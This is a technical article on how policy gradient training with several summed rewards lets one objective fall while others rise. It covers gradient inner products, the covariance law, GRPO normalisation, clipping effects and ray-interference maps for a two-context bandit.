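# When one objective dominates: training dynamics of policy gradient with several rewards

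## Several rewards, one policy, one gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models usually want outputs to have several qualities, so they score each quality separately and add up the scores. The total can then rise while one of the scores falls. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) rewarded a small language model for answering mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Its answers became shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, still above its starting level. When they trained the same model on accuracy alone, its accuracy finished at 0.535.

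### Policies, rewards and the weighted sum

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. For a language model the input x is a prompt, the output y is a completion, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, produces y in answer to x. A reward is a number r(x, y) attached to that completion. With K different rewards there are K expected rewards,

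J_k(θ) = E[ r_k(x, y) ],

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the policy's own completions. Each J_k is an objective. Training maximises their weighted sum, J = w_1 J_1 + … + w_K J_K. The same weights applied to one completion give its scalarised score, s = w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K, and J is simply the average of s. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the update follows ∇J = w_1 ∇J_1 + … + w_K ∇J_K, the joint gradient.

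Summing rewards this way is common. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds up rewards for format, for a correct first answer and for judging that answer correctly. *Mental-R1* (2026), which trains a model for mental health assessment, gives +α or −α for format and +η or −η for the answer. These weights set the trade-off between the two, so a correct answer in the wrong format outscores a wrong answer in the right format only if η is larger than α.

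### The policy gradient

Language models are softmax policies. The model computes a real number called a logit, l_y, for each option y, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities: π(y) = exp(l_y) / Σ exp(l_y'), where the sum runs over all the options. The model does this token by token, and the probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities. Derivations often treat the whole completion as one action, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, finds that many implementations do too.

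REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, rests on one line of algebra (for a single prompt):

∇J = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) s(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ].

The middle step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The last form is the useful one, because sampling can estimate it: draw completions from the policy, score them, and move the parameters in the direction that makes each completion more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. When every output has its own logit, the gradient takes a simpler form, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use for their convergence proofs:

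∂J/∂l_y = π(y) · (s(y) − s̄),

where s̄ is the policy's average score. In words: push each output up in proportion to how often it occurs and how far it beats the average.

The first of those factors is easy to underrate. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the brevity reward has twice the weight of the accuracy reward. With the starting probabilities below, the average score is 1.6.

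| Answer | Probability | Accuracy reward | Brevity reward | Score | Push on logit | Change in probability per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.114 |
| Short, wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +0.16 | +0.093 |
| Short, correct | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.021 |

The short correct answer has the best score, but the short wrong answer gets the larger push because it occurs four times as often. As a result, accuracy (the combined probability of the two correct answers) falls and brevity rises.

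The advantage of an output y is s(y) − s̄. The average s̄ is a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from every score to reduce noise. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the terms π(y) ∇log π(y) therefore sum to zero. The samples come from the current policy ("on-policy" sampling), so an output that the policy rarely produces rarely contributes to an update.

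Many current methods compute their baseline from a group of completions to the same prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each completion's reward the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) sets out this procedure step by step. The two subtractions differ only by a constant factor, G/(G − 1) for a group of G completions, so the main difference between the two advantages is the division. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of about 3 on a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, and about 1 on a prompt that it solves half the time.

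Group methods can also cancel the effect of the weights in a sum of rewards. If every completion in a group has the right format, the format reward adds the same constant to each score, and the subtraction removes it. *Mental-R1* notes that the weight η then has no effect either, because only the answer reward still varies and the division cancels its scale. This can happen on a large share of the prompts.

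### Why objectives affect each other

Objectives interact in two places, one of which is the policy's parameters. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on one prompt can change its behavior on others. This would not happen if the policy stored a separate table of logits for each prompt. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that even a little sharing can cause interference. Its smallest example has two contexts, each with a different correct action, and separate weights for each context except for one shared bias term. Raising the bias towards the correct action in one context makes the wrong action more likely in the other.

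The effect has an exact first-order form. Take an update with learning rate η on a completion y to prompt x, with advantage A. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive the change it causes in the log-probability of some other completion y' to another prompt x':

η · A · ⟨∇log π(y|x), ∇log π(y'|x')⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way. Reinforcing y makes y' more likely if the inner product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nguyen and colleagues trained language models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked correct solutions that the original model had produced. Average accuracy on the test problems rose, but those solutions became less likely. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer test problems than the original when given 256 attempts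 at each.

Rewards also interact because the probabilities of all completions to one prompt sum to one, so raising the probability of one completion lowers the total probability of the others. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the logit changes for a single sampled output with probability P, advantage A and learning rate η. The sampled output's logit changes by ηA(1 − P), and each alternative's logit changes by −ηA times that alternative's probability. These changes sum to zero, and when A is positive, the logits of the most probable alternatives fall the most. More model capacity would not remove this constraint, but it puts two rewards in conflict only where different outputs earn them.

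### Small steps and finite samples

Most derivations about these dynamics replace training with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the parameters move along a smooth path, dθ/dt = ∇J. By the chain rule each objective then changes at the rate

dJ_k/dt = ⟨∇J_k, ∇J⟩.

This lets us study training as a differential equation, whose fixed points and curves we can sometimes write down exactly.

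Real training departs from the flow in a few ways. Steps have a finite size, and *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) finds that how closely they follow the flow depends on the curvature of the training landscape around the flow's path. For deep networks, moderately small steps may stay close to it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales each prompt's contribution, so its average step is not quite the gradient of J once there are many prompts. Clipping, which caps how far one update can move a probability, matters less. Rad and colleagues calculate that it leaves the leading-order motion unchanged when steps are small.

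Sampling is probably the more serious departure. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) writes a GRPO step as an average drift plus mean-zero noise, which comes from drawing a finite group and estimating the advantage within it. Rad and colleagues put the typical size of the noise at G^(−1/2), so quadrupling the group halves it. But the average drift can be a poor guide to what happens to rare outputs. The short correct answer in the table has probability 0.1 and is absent from 43 percent of groups of eight. At probability 0.01, it would be absent from 92 percent. The flow gives such an answer a small, steady push, whereas a real run gives it no push in most steps, and other outputs may take its remaining probability before it is sampled.

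### What counts as an objective

The mathematics applies whenever the total splits into parts that can be measured separately, and separate reward terms are the most obvious case. Schaul and colleagues list multiple tasks, contexts, starting points and opponents as components of a single J, and the levels of a game also qualify. Nguyen and colleagues treat each problem as an objective, so a model trained on one correctness reward over thousands of problems has thousands of objectives. In such cases, each task or problem is weighted by how often it appears in the training data, whether or not anyone chose that weighting.

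Two rewards on the same completion can affect each other through both parameters and probability mass. Two tasks with different prompts share only parameters, so giving each task its own network would separate them completely, but it would not separate rewards for accuracy and brevity on a single answer.

### Trade-offs, delays and ties

A falling objective looks the same on a training chart whatever the reason for the fall. Sometimes the objectives cannot all be met. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) uses "conflict" for cases where maximising one objective makes another worse. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The set of such policies is the Pareto front. A reward for showing every step of the working and a reward for staying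 under twenty words will conflict on any hard problem. Longer training does not help there, and the developer has to choose a point on the front. The weights determine that point, often without anyone noticing, because the weighted sum hides the conflict inside one number, as *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out.

Accuracy and brevity in the table are compatible, because a policy that always gives the short correct answer earns the maximum reward for both. Under gradient flow from those starting probabilities, accuracy still drops from 0.6 to about 0.4 before climbing to 1 as the short correct answer overtakes the short wrong one. A run stopped at the dip would appear to show a trade-off. Schaul and colleagues coined the name "ray interference" for a pattern in which a learner acquires compatible objectives one at a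 time, with long plateaus between them. Accuracy is sure to recover here because, as Mei and colleagues prove, softmax policy gradient always converges to the best output when gradients are exact, each output has its own logit, and there is a single best output. This guarantee does not extend to finite samples, and a delay can become permanent if the good output disappears from the samples.

Training can also favour one behaviour over another that earns exactly the same reward, in which case no objective falls. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows this with a reward for correctness. A policy that always gives the same correct solution and one that spreads its probability evenly over every correct solution both score the maximum, yet training moves the policy towards the first. In a toy problem with three correct outputs that started with equal probabilities,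 GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to be over-represented in the samples until it had crowded out the others.

Theorists disagree about how much of this is chance, and the answer depends on the update rule. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) treats GRPO as neutral between equally correct solutions, so that only batch noise moves the policy among them, until a few remain. Rad and colleagues find that even the noiseless flow favours the solution that starts out most probable. The logit formula above supports them for plain gradient steps. If two outputs have the same above-average score, their logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the more probable output pulls further ahead. Rad and colleagues also derive the flow for a step with a penalty on the distance from the current policy. Under that flow, only noise changes the ratio between the probabilities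 of two equally rewarded outputs.

Ties also complicate the evidence on interference. The falling likelihoods that Nguyen and colleagues measured could come partly from a model settling on one of several correct solutions to the same problem, which harms no objective. Their count of problems solved in 256 attempts is better evidence that learning some problems made the model worse at others, because switching between correct solutions would not lower the count.

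## Working out which objectives an update raises and which it lowers

A short calculation shows which objectives a small update will raise and which it will lower. It can use either the objectives' gradients or, in a version called the covariance law, only the rewards of sampled outputs. The covariance law takes much less computation, but it doesn't account for interference between prompts caused by their shared parameters.

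### Rates of change from the gradients

Write g_k for ∇J_k, the gradient of objective k. Under gradient flow, J_k changes at the rate ⟨g_k, ∇J⟩. The joint gradient is a weighted sum, so this rate is one too:

dJ_k/dt = w_1⟨g_k, g_1⟩ + … + w_K⟨g_k, g_K⟩.

One of these terms is w_k‖g_k‖², the objective's weight times the squared length of its own gradient. This term is never negative when the weights are positive, but the others can have either sign.

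Now multiply each objective's rate by its weight and add the results:

Σ w_k dJ_k/dt = ⟨Σ w_k g_k, ∇J⟩ = ‖∇J‖².

A vector's squared length is positive unless the vector is zero, so the weighted total rises at every policy where learning has not stopped, even if some objectives fall. At least one objective therefore rises at each of these policies.

For two objectives, the condition for a fall is short. With ρ for the cosine between the two gradients, the first objective's rate is

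dJ_1/dt = ‖g_1‖ · (w_1‖g_1‖ + ρ w_2‖g_2‖),

so J_1 falls when w_1‖g_1‖ + ρ w_2‖g_2‖ is below zero. Schaul and colleagues derive the same condition for an unweighted sum. A fall requires a negative cosine, but a negative cosine is not enough. The other objective's gradient, multiplied by its weight, must also be long enough to outweigh the first objective's own.

Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and the cosine is −0.5, so their inner product is −1.5. With both weights equal to 1, the first objective changes at the rate 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the second at 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the rates are 0.375 and 1.125, so both objectives rise, although the policy and the cosine are the same. The second objective rises more slowly than before, partly because the weights now sum to 1 instead of 2. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which also sum to 1, would give rates of −0.25 and 3.75.

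In this example the first objective rises if w_1 is more than 1.5 times w_2, and the second rises if w_1 is less than 6 times w_2. More generally, when ρ is negative, both rise if the ratio w_1‖g_1‖ / w_2‖g_2‖ lies between |ρ| and 1/|ρ|. This range is 0.5 to 2 at ρ = −0.5 and narrows to 0.9 to 1.11 at ρ = −0.9. It is empty only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In nearly every case, therefore, some choice of weights will raise both objectives for at least one step, and many methods that adjust weights or gradients during training are designed to find such a choice.

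### What makes a gradient long

The simplest influence on the joint gradient is the scale of each reward. Scoring a quality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 makes its gradient ten times as long, which has the same effect on the joint gradient as multiplying its weight by ten. Equal weights therefore do not give rewards with different scales equal influence on the update.

The other main influence is how much the reward varies among the outputs that the policy produces. For a single prompt, subtracting the baseline J_k gives g_k = E[(r_k − J_k) ∇log π], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

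‖g_k‖ ≤ σ_k · √E‖∇log π‖²,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of r_k over the policy's outputs. The second factor is the same for every objective. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the policy earns with probability p, σ_k is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. The gradient is also short when the policy almost always succeeds.

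An objective can have a small gradient without being satisfied. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a policy that never reaches a rewarded state has a gradient of zero, however far it is from the best policy.

The small example of Schaul and colleagues has two contexts and one shared bias term, and J_1 and J_2 are the probabilities of the correct action in each context. The cosine between their gradients is −0.5 at every policy, and the length of each gradient is √2 · J_k(1 − J_k), so only the lengths determine which objective falls. At J_1 = 0.1 and J_2 = 0.5, the weaker objective, J_1, falls at a rate of about 0.006 while J_2 rises at about 0.10. If J_1 were 0.3 and J_2 were still 0.5, J_1 would rise too.

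### More than two objectives

With K objectives, the inner products form a K × K table called the Gram matrix, G, whose entry in row k and column j is ⟨g_k, g_j⟩. Multiplying G by the list of weights gives every objective's rate of change. An objective can rise when combined with any one of the others and still fall when combined with all of them, so checking pairs is not enough. Suppose four objectives have gradients of length 1 and weights of 1, and the first gradient has a cosine of −0.4 with each of the other three. The first objective's rate is 0.6 when combined with any one of the others, but −0.2 when combined with all three. This matters most when each training problem counts as an objective, because thousands of slightly negative inner products can add up.

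In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the Gram matrix to analyse the training of role-playing agents, whose replies are scored separately for conversational quality, knowledge of the persona and style. To first order, a step with weights w raises the weighted total by η · wᵀGw. From this they argue that the total rises faster if the weights favour rewards that are above their recent trend and have large gradients. That may be right for the total, but it can hurt an objective with a small gradient, because moving weight away from that objective reduces the only term in its rate of change that is sure to be positive.

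### The covariance law

Computing a separate gradient for every objective takes an extra backward pass through the network for each one. Lu and Jiang derive a rule that needs only the rewards. They start by imagining that training could choose the new output probabilities directly, without going through the parameters. For a given prompt, let the new policy be the distribution q that maximises

E_q[s] − (1/η) · KL(q‖π).

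The first term is the average score under q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the current policy π, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)), which is zero when q and π are identical and grows as they separate. A smaller η makes the penalty heavier, so the step is smaller.

To find the maximum, add a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero. This gives log(q(y)/π(y)) = η s(y) + constant, so the new policy is

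π⁺(y) = π(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is called an exponential tilt. It multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows with its score. An output that had zero probability keeps it, because a tilt can only reweight what the policy already produces.

The law follows in two more lines. For small η, exp(η s) is approximately 1 + η s and Z is approximately 1 + η s̄, so

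π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) · (1 + η (s(y) − s̄)).

Multiplying both sides by r_k(y) and summing over outputs gives the change in objective k:

ΔJ_k = η · Cov(r_k, s) + terms of order η².

An objective rises if the outputs that earn more of its reward also tend to have higher total scores. With many prompts, the right-hand side is the average of each prompt's covariance. The proof requires bounded rewards and scores whose exponentials have finite averages. Most reward functions meet these conditions.

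The covariance should be computed within each prompt and then averaged across prompts, because pooling the whole batch can give the wrong sign. Suppose a model usually gives short, correct answers to easy problems and long, wrong answers to hard ones. Brevity and accuracy would then be positively correlated across the batch, even if the shorter answers to any given problem were more often wrong.

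For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits up in the same way as the gradient rate did:

Cov(r_k, s) = w_1 Cov(r_k, r_1) + … + w_K Cov(r_k, r_K).

Standard deviations replace gradient lengths, and correlations replace cosines. So with two rewards whose correlation is c, the first objective falls when w_1σ_1 + c·w_2σ_2 is negative. The weighted sum of all the covariances is the variance of the score, which cannot be negative, so some objective rises unless every output scores the same. Liao and colleagues give an example of tied scores in which three replies earn the rewards (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and all receive the same advantage under equal weights. If these were the only possible replies, no objective would move.

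### Two competing answers

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that has only two outputs, "good" and "bad" as judged by one particular objective. Let p be the probability of the bad one. Each tilt adds η(s_bad − s_good) to the log-odds of the bad output, log(p/(1 − p)). If the bad output has the higher score, p climbs towards 1 and the objective falls at every step. The covariance is

Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p) · (r_good − r_bad) · (s_good − s_bad),

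which is negative throughout.

Suppose a policy chooses only between the long correct answer and the short wrong answer from the earlier table, which score 1 and 2. If the two start out equally likely and η is 0.1, accuracy drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in 22 steps. Meanwhile, accuracy's covariance with the score shrinks from −0.25 to −0.09, because the factor p(1 − p) gets smaller as the policy settles on the wrong answer. A covariance near zero can therefore mean either that two rewards do not conflict or that training has already driven one of them close to its minimum.

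### Weights under which both objectives rise

A slightly larger example shows how narrow the range of suitable weights can be. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely answers, with accuracy rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and brevity rewards of 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.8. The variance of accuracy is 0.25, the variance of brevity is 0.17, and their covariance is −0.2. If accuracy has weight 1 and brevity has weight β, the two objectives change at the rates

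accuracy: 0.25 − 0.2β
brevity: 0.17β − 0.2

| Brevity weight β | Rate for accuracy | Rate for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 1.2 | +0.01 | +0.004 |
| 2 | −0.15 | +0.14 |

At equal weights, the four answers score 1, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, so the step moves probability from the fourth answer, which is wrong and fairly short, to the second, which is correct and fairly long. Accuracy rises and brevity falls. Doubling the weight on brevity makes brevity rise and accuracy fall. Both rise only if β, the weight on brevity relative to accuracy, is between about 1.18 and 1.25. The range is this narrow because the two rewards have a correlation of −0.97, and a developer who picked round numbers for the weights would almost certainly miss it. Even within the range progress is slow. At β = 1.2, accuracy rises at a fifth of the rate it has at equal weights.

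### When gradients and covariances disagree

The covariance law describes an exponential tilt of the output distribution, whereas ordinary training takes a step in the parameters. The natural gradient multiplies ∇J by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, F = E[∇log π ∇log πᵀ], which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the output probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that a natural gradient step is exactly an exponential tilt when every output has its own logit.

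The plain gradient gives a different answer even in that simple setting. With separate logits, the two rates are

covariance law: Σ π(y) · (r_k(y) − J_k) · (s(y) − s̄)
plain gradient: Σ π(y)² · (r_k(y) − J_k) · (s(y) − s̄).

Squaring the probability gives common outputs more influence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a matching pair of formulas for the change in the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The change depends on the covariance of log π with the advantage under the natural gradient, and with the advantage times π under the plain gradient.

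When all outputs are equally likely, as in the four-answer example, the two rates differ only by a constant factor and always have the same sign. They also have the same sign for the three answers in the earlier table, where accuracy changes at −0.16 under the covariance law and −0.093 under the plain gradient. But the signs can differ when a policy has one common answer and many rare ones. Suppose a short wrong answer has probability 0.5, and twenty short correct answers and thirty long wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. With equal weights, the covariance of accuracy with the score is +0.22, so a tilt would raise accuracy. Under the plain gradient, accuracy falls at a rate of about −0.003 because, as in the earlier table, the common wrong answer gets the largest push, although it scores only slightly above the average.

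This probably exaggerates the problem for real language models. Twenty phrasings of one correct answer would share many tokens and rely on much of the same network, so reinforcing one would usually make the others more likely too.

Sharing parameters across prompts causes a more basic disagreement between the law and the plain gradient. A tilt changes the probabilities for each prompt separately, so it cannot produce interference between tasks that use different prompts. On a prompt from the first task, only that task's reward varies, and its covariance with the score is its variance times its weight. The law therefore never gives a task a negative rate. In the example of Schaul and colleagues at J_1 = 0.1 and J_2 = 0.5, the covariance for the first context is +0.09, yet the plain gradient lowers J_1 through the shared bias.

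That network has parameters that could raise both objectives together, and a natural gradient step would use them. In a larger network, even the natural gradient may fail to raise both. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that the natural gradient fits the advantages by least squares, with the entries of ∇log π as features, and then tilts the policy by the fitted values. If the features cannot reproduce the advantages, the step departs from the tilt that the law assumes. The law still holds if the fitted advantage replaces the score, but calculating the fitted advantage requires gradients again.

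Most real training uses neither plain nor natural gradient steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO typically runs with the optimiser AdamW, which is hard to analyse. They study plain and natural gradients instead, and treat the agreement between the two as support for their conclusions. AdamW rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, which can change which objective falls. If we ignore momentum and weight decay, its step has the form D∇J, where D is a positive definite matrix. The weighted sum of the objectives' rates of change is then ∇JᵀD∇J, which is positive, so at least one objective still rises.

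When several rewards score the same completion, their covariance is a reasonable first check for conflict, because it measures conflict within a single prompt. It is close to useless when tasks have separate prompts, and determining whether one task harms another then requires the gradients.

### What GRPO and clipping change

Lu and Jiang prove a version of the law that covers GRPO's division by the standard deviation, again assuming a natural gradient step with separate logits. They show that an objective changes in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the number assigned to each completion in training, whatever that number is.

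GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the score on each prompt can reverse the direction in which an objective moves. Suppose accuracy has a covariance with the score of +0.10 on one prompt and −0.06 on another, and the score's standard deviations are 1 and 0.3. The average covariance is +0.02, so a tilt on the raw scores would raise accuracy. After the division, the values are +0.10 and −0.20, which average −0.05, so accuracy falls. Prompts whose scores vary little thus have more influence under GRPO than they would if raw covariances were averaged.

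Clipping also changes these numbers. GRPO often takes several steps on one batch of samples. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. A token stops contributing to the gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio has risen above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio has fallen below 1 − ε. Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step on a batch.

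Lu and Jiang give a condition under which an objective that would have risen without clipping will not fall with it. Call the objective's rate under the unclipped natural gradient its margin, γ, and let D be the part of the gradient that clipping removes. The objective is safe if

‖F^(−1/2) D‖ ≤ γ / ‖F^(−1/2) g_k‖.

The clipped part must be small relative to the margin, so even a little clipping could stop an objective that was barely rising from rising at all. This condition is a worst case because it assumes that everything removed was helping the objective, when clipping may just as well remove terms that were harming it.

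The evidence that training runs meet this condition is indirect. When Lu and Jiang repeated their mathematics experiments with clipped GRPO, interference appeared on much the same models. They take this to confirm that the law still holds with clipping, but a run could show the same pattern without meeting the condition.

Park and colleagues show that clipping can also change a policy when the rewards carry no information. With random rewards, the unclipped part of the expected change in entropy is zero, but clipping still changes the entropy to first order. Entropy tends to rise when clipping removes tokens with negative advantages and fall when it removes tokens with positive advantages. These directions depend on language models placing most of their probability on a few tokens.

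For a natural gradient step, the same algebra works with any reward in place of entropy. An objective whose reward has zero covariance with the score can therefore still drift if the clipped tokens come from outputs where that reward is unusually high or low. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' finding that clipping leaves the leading-order motion unchanged, because their result is for steps too small to push the ratios past the clipping limits.

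### Beyond a single small step

Both rules describe the effect of one small step. For a finite step along the joint gradient, Lu and Jiang prove that J_k does not fall as long as the learning rate is at most

2⟨g_k, ∇J⟩ / (L_k‖∇J‖²),

where L_k is a bound on how quickly the gradient of J_k changes as the parameters move. In the earlier example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this allows a learning rate of 1.33/L_1 for the first objective and 4/L_2 for the second. If the two bounds are similar, the objective that is rising more slowly limits the step.

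Many small steps can also have a different overall effect from the first one, because the covariance depends on the policy and can change sign as the policy moves. In the table of three answers, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the long correct, short wrong and short correct answers. With brevity at twice the weight of accuracy, the covariance of accuracy with the score is b(c − a). It starts out negative because the long correct answer is more common than the short correct one. Each tilt raises c relative to a, and once c is larger, accuracy begins to rise. Under repeated small tilts, accuracy falls only to 0.53 before it recovers. Under the plain gradient it falls further, to about 0.4, because the short correct answer's low probability slows its growth.

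In the four-answer example, by contrast, both objectives rise at first when β = 1.2. But the second answer has a score of 1.24 and the third only 1.2, so repeated tilts eventually put nearly all the probability on the second. Brevity climbs from 0.5 to about 0.51, is back at 0.5 when the step sizes add up to about 11, and ends at 0.2. Every fixed weight that raises both objectives on the first step eventually lowers brevity below its starting value, because the second answer has the highest score whenever β is below 1.25.

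Lu and Jiang report a mismatch of this kind in their mathematics runs, where accuracy fell even though its covariance with the score was negative on almost no prompts. They attribute this to the law being local. Interference through shared parameters, which the covariances don't include, could also have contributed.

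## Mapping the regions where only one objective improves

For a small enough problem, we can calculate the rates of change for every policy and map where each objective rises and falls. Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind drew such a map in 2019 to explain why learning curves in deep reinforcement learning can flatten for a long time and then start to climb again. They attributed this to interference combined with coupling, which means that the policy generates its own training data and so learns slowly about whatever it does badly. They called the combination ray interference because the arrows on their map looked to them a little like a ray, the fish.

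### Two contexts and one shared bias

The map describes their two-context example, a contextual bandit in which the learner sees a context, picks one of two actions and receives a reward, with no further steps. Action 1 is correct in context 1, and action 2 is correct in context 2. A correct action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. As before, J_1 and J_2 are the probabilities of acting correctly in contexts 1 and 2.

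With two actions, the softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Once the redundant parameters are gone, three numbers describe the policy:

J_1 = σ(θ_1 + θ_3)
J_2 = σ(θ_2 − θ_3)

Here θ_1 affects only context 1, θ_2 affects only context 2, and θ_3 is the shared bias towards action 1.

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ). Writing u_k for J_k(1 − J_k), the gradients are

∇J_1 = u_1 · (1, 0, 1)
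∇J_2 = u_2 · (0, 1, −1).

The two vectors in brackets each have length √2 and their inner product is −1, which is why the cosine is always −1/2. Adding the gradients with equal weights and taking inner products gives the rates:

dJ_1/dt = 2u_1² − u_1u_2 = u_1(2u_1 − u_2)
dJ_2/dt = 2u_2² − u_1u_2 = u_2(2u_2 − u_1)

Although the policy has three parameters, the current values of J_1 and J_2 alone determine how both will change, so the whole map fits in a square with J_1 on the horizontal axis and J_2 on the vertical.

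### Drawing the map

A policy is in a winner-take-all region for objective k if

dJ_k/dt > 0, and dJ_j/dt ≤ 0 for every other objective j.

The boundaries of these regions are null clines, curves on which one objective's rate is zero. Inside the square, the rate of J_1 is zero when 2u_1 = u_2, and the rate of J_2 is zero when u_1 = 2u_2. Written out, the null clines are

2J_1(1 − J_1) = J_2(1 − J_2)
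J_1(1 − J_1) = 2J_2(1 − J_2).

The first equation describes a hyperbola. Its left branch starts at the corner (0, 0), curves inwards to J_1 = 0.146 at J_2 = 0.5, and returns to the corner (0, 1). The right branch is its mirror image, running from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and reaching J_1 = 0.854. J_1 falls and J_2 rises in the thin strip between each branch and the nearest side of the square. The second equation describes the same hyperbola rotated by 90 degrees, and J_2 falls and J_1 rises in the corresponding strips along the bottom and top.

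The four strips touch only at the corners and together cover about 38 percent of the square. Both objectives rise everywhere else, including along both diagonals.

| J_1 | J_2 | Rate of J_1 | Rate of J_2 | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.0015 | +0.026 | left strip |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.0047 | +0.021 | both rise |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.063 | +0.063 | both rise |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.0074 | +0.11 | right strip |

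For the first row, u_1 = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and u_2 = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. J_1 therefore changes at a rate of 0.0475 × (0.095 − 0.1275), which is about −0.0015. In the second row, u_1 is 0.09 and 2u_1 is larger than u_2, so J_1 rises.

The left and bottom strips are more harmful than the right and top strips because the weaker objective falls in them. In the right and top strips, the objective that falls is already ahead, and it loses a little while the other catches up.

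Along the flow from (0.05, 0.15), the weaker objective, J_1, falls until it reaches about 0.007, when J_2 is already at 0.987. J_1 then starts to rise. J_2 peaks at 0.993, then drops to about 0.95 while J_1 catches up, because the path has entered the top strip. Both finally approach 1.

The start at (0.10, 0.15) is outside the strips, so both objectives rise at first. J_2 rises more than four times as fast as J_1, and the path crosses the null cline when J_2 reaches about 0.27. J_1 has risen only to 0.11 by then, and it begins to fall. This happens because the gap between the two log-odds, log(J/(1 − J)), grows at the rate 3(u_2 − u_1), so while both objectives are below one half, whichever is ahead pulls further ahead. The two stay equal only if they start exactly equal. A policy can therefore start where both objectives rise and still make one of them worse later.

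### The chance of starting in a winner-take-all region

Near the corner (0, 0), J(1 − J) is almost the same as J, so the null clines are almost straight lines, J_2 = 2J_1 and J_1 = 2J_2. The first makes an angle of arctan(1/2), or 26.6 degrees, with the vertical axis. The second makes the same angle with the horizontal axis. The two winner-take-all wedges therefore take up 53.1 of the 90 degrees, and a start in a random direction from the corner lands in one of them with probability

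2 arctan(1/2) / (π/2) = (4/π) arctan(1/2) ≈ 0.59.

Schaul and colleagues assume here that training starts close to the corner and that every direction is equally likely. The second assumption matters less than the first. The chance would be 50 percent if J_1 and J_2 were instead independent and uniform between zero and the same small maximum, and 67 percent if their total were fixed at a small value and every split of it were equally likely.

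Starting near the corner is a stronger assumption. A two-action policy with small random weights chooses almost at random, which puts it near the centre of the square, well away from all four strips. Schaul and colleagues concede that low initial performance is artificial with two actions, but argue that it becomes plausible with many actions that each stand for a whole course of behaviour. This seems right for language models, which can start with a very low chance of solving a hard problem. But the 59 percent figure is specific to this bandit and is not an estimate for real training runs.

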